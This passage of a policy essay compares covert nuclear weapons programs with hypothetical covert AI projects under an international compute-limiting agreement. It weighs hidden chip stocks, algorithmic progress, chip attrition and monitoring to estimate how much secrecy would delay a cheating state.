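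Chips could also go missing after the deal begins. According to Forethought, the plan would let the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The first increase alone would take it from 200 million H100e to 20 billion. If inspectors lost track of one in ten thousand of those, 2 million H100e would be missing, more than the median estimate of what China could hide at the start. Forethought worries that a single project could then secretly carry out an intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence within a week, and that more and more companies and countries would become able to do so during the 2030s. A defector could also immediately use every published technique that regulators had banned, at whatever scale its chips allowed.

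Someone might also discover a very efficient new kind of AI. One critic assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of about a petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second. An H100 is rated at nearly two, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million would match roughly 3 million brains. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips would be plentiful and the 200-to-1 gap would hardly matter. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers that the base rate of such sudden improvements at far below frontier compute is low. That is a fair reason to think one unlikely in any given year, but a weaker reason to think one unlikely over fourteen years, with much of the research public and AI systems doing more of it.

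The AI Futures Project does not claim much precision for the estimate. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) included covert projects among the subjects where more research could considerably improve the analysis. The AI Futures Project also doesn't rely on the delay alone. Its researchers expect that a covert operation of this size would very likely be found, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and monitoring would make them confident that none existed. These expectations about discovery could be right even if the estimate of the delay is badly wrong.

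### The case that weapons history overstates the penalty

A typical covert bomb program had to build an industry in secret, and any part of it could fail, attract attention or be delayed for years waiting for a foreign supplier. A covert AI project has only one bulky input, its chips. Once they are in a building with enough power, nearly everything else can arrive over a network. The chips are ready to use on the first day, and a government may be able to get them by leaving some that it already owns off a declaration.

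Improving the methods takes few of those chips. By Barnett's count, researchers developed about two-thirds of the innovations in two prominent models with less hardware than 16 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep that many outside monitored sites. A bomb program could not do a similar share of its work with equipment that inspectors allowed.

Copying also helps a covert AI project more than it helps a covert weapons program. Espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb program two or three years at most, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights skips the entire training run and can use copies of the model as AI researchers.

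Waiting also helps a covert AI project in a way that it never helped a covert bomb program. A bomb will take as much uranium next year as it does this year. Enrichment became far cheaper, but that took about two decades. AI developers cut the compute needed for a given result several-fold every year, and many publish their methods, so waiting two years reduces a tenfold penalty to less than fourfold.

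Better methods alone may still bring a lot of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AI can fully automate AI research, software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before the gains run out. A project with a fixed stock of hidden chips would never exhaust that range, and even one working alone might make some progress. A member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project that still had 100,000 chips in a world that had dismantled its chip factories in 2030. By 2040, the project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient, a gain of between 1.3× and 1.6× a year, and be a few years from automating AI research.

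If this is right, a state that would have needed seventeen years to build a bomb might need only three to build something more dangerous. Governments that based their expectations on Iraq and Libya would then greatly overestimate how much time they have.

### The case that weapons history understates the penalty

Secrecy often made bomb programs slower and less efficient, but it did not make the bomb less useful, because a bomb from a small plant is as destructive as one from a large plant. Iran planned Fordow at about a seventeenth of the size of Natanz, and the plant could still have enriched enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

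An AI cluster reduced by the same factor produces a weaker AI. Berg and Ho calculate that an open American national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100s and do 3 × 10^29 FLOP in a hundred days, thirty times the compute of the training run in the worked example. With the same methods, 500,000 chips would take almost fifteen years to do that much computation, and by then the national project would be working on something else.

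No weapons program in the record had a handicap like this. Iraq and the Soviet Union hid programs with thousands of staff, and they could operate at the scale they needed because it was small relative to a national economy. Frontier AI is now one of the largest industrial efforts in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments of a single family of chips, Broadcom's TPUs, reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That one quarter's shipments exceed the AI Futures Project's median estimate of all the compute China could hide by 2029.

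The hidden share of chips also shrinks over time, because new chips go to registered sites and the hidden ones wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan suggested that most GPUs break after about five years of use, though good data on this is scarce. If between 5 and 20 percent of the chips fail each year, a 13-year project ends with about 5 to 50 percent of its original chips. The project could make them last longer by switching them off while it waits for better methods, but it couldn't run experiments on them in the meantime.

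Better methods help a covert project less than they seem to if most of the gain appears only on large computers, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. If the project reads about another such discovery, it gets only the smaller gain that the method gives small models.

Finally, a country can have a more capable AI without having a usable weapon. A bomb threatens an enemy as soon as it sits on an aircraft or a missile. The same commenter argued that a government with a secret superintelligence would probably still have to build factories, robots and drones before it could defeat anyone, and that other countries would notice. A member of the AI Futures Project made the related point that under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage, because everybody else would have powerful AI too. On this view, a bomb should be compared with an AI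 strong enough to overcome all the others, and a small hidden cluster may never produce such an AI.

### Which assumptions decide between them

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. The earlier bomb projects that succeeded took about seven years and the later ones seventeen, which is ten years longer, or 2.4 times as long, though secrecy explains only part of that difference. In the worked example, the open run takes 0.8 years and the covert one 2.9, which is 2.1 years longer, or 3.6 times as long. Weapons history therefore overstates the AI penalty in years and understates it as a multiple. The multiple is less reliable because it varies widely with the size of the run and the speed of the chips. At the higher chip speed, the open project finishes in 0.3 years and the covert one in about 2.1, so the multiple rises to 6.5 while the delay falls to 1.7 years. The delay in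 years is also more useful to governments that want to know how long they have to respond.

The case for overstatement is about delay in reaching a fixed goal, while the case for understatement is about lag behind a moving frontier and the ceiling on what a state can hide. Both can be true of one project, which might train its 10^28 FLOP model in only three years and still be a hundred times behind the frontier when it finishes. The three years matter if the model is dangerous in itself, for instance because it can help make a biological weapon, and the hundredfold gap matters if the model is dangerous only when it outclasses every rival.

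An agreement changes which measure of the penalty applies. Under a complete halt, the covert project is only delayed, so the case that the penalty is overstated gets much stronger. Under Plan A, the open frontier would keep advancing until 2035, while a hidden project fell behind, before standing still until 2040, during which time the hidden project could catch up.

After that, the most important assumption is how fast published methods improve and how well they work on small clusters. MIRI's researcher guessed that taking the top 500 people off frontier research would cut progress in algorithms to about a third of its current rate. Because the gains compound, a third of the current 3× a year is about 1.4× a year. At that pace, the training run in the table would take 13 years on 10,000 hidden chips, compared with five years at 3×. Limits on chips and limits on research each add more delay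 when the other is also working. Someone who expects both to work will predict a penalty longer than any in the bomb record, while someone who expects research to continue freely will predict a few years at most.

How much work remains when the agreement begins also matters. The AI Futures Project's fourteen-year estimate starts from a deal signed about a year before AI can automate coding at the leading companies. Its researchers consider covert projects much more worrying if the deal comes after that point, because the cheater would already have the software it needs to speed up its research. The deal could easily come that late, since Anthropic estimates that its model was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development work three years before the scenario's deal.

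A supervised experiment could replace some of these guesses. MIRI's researcher discusses a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would give a team as many chips as they thought a cheater might have and see how far it got. This would measure the effect of having few chips fairly directly, but not the effects of vetting staff or keeping them from talking to each other. The team would also have to do the research that the agreement is meant to prevent, and if the pessimists are right about how little compute it takes, the team might end up building dangerous AI.
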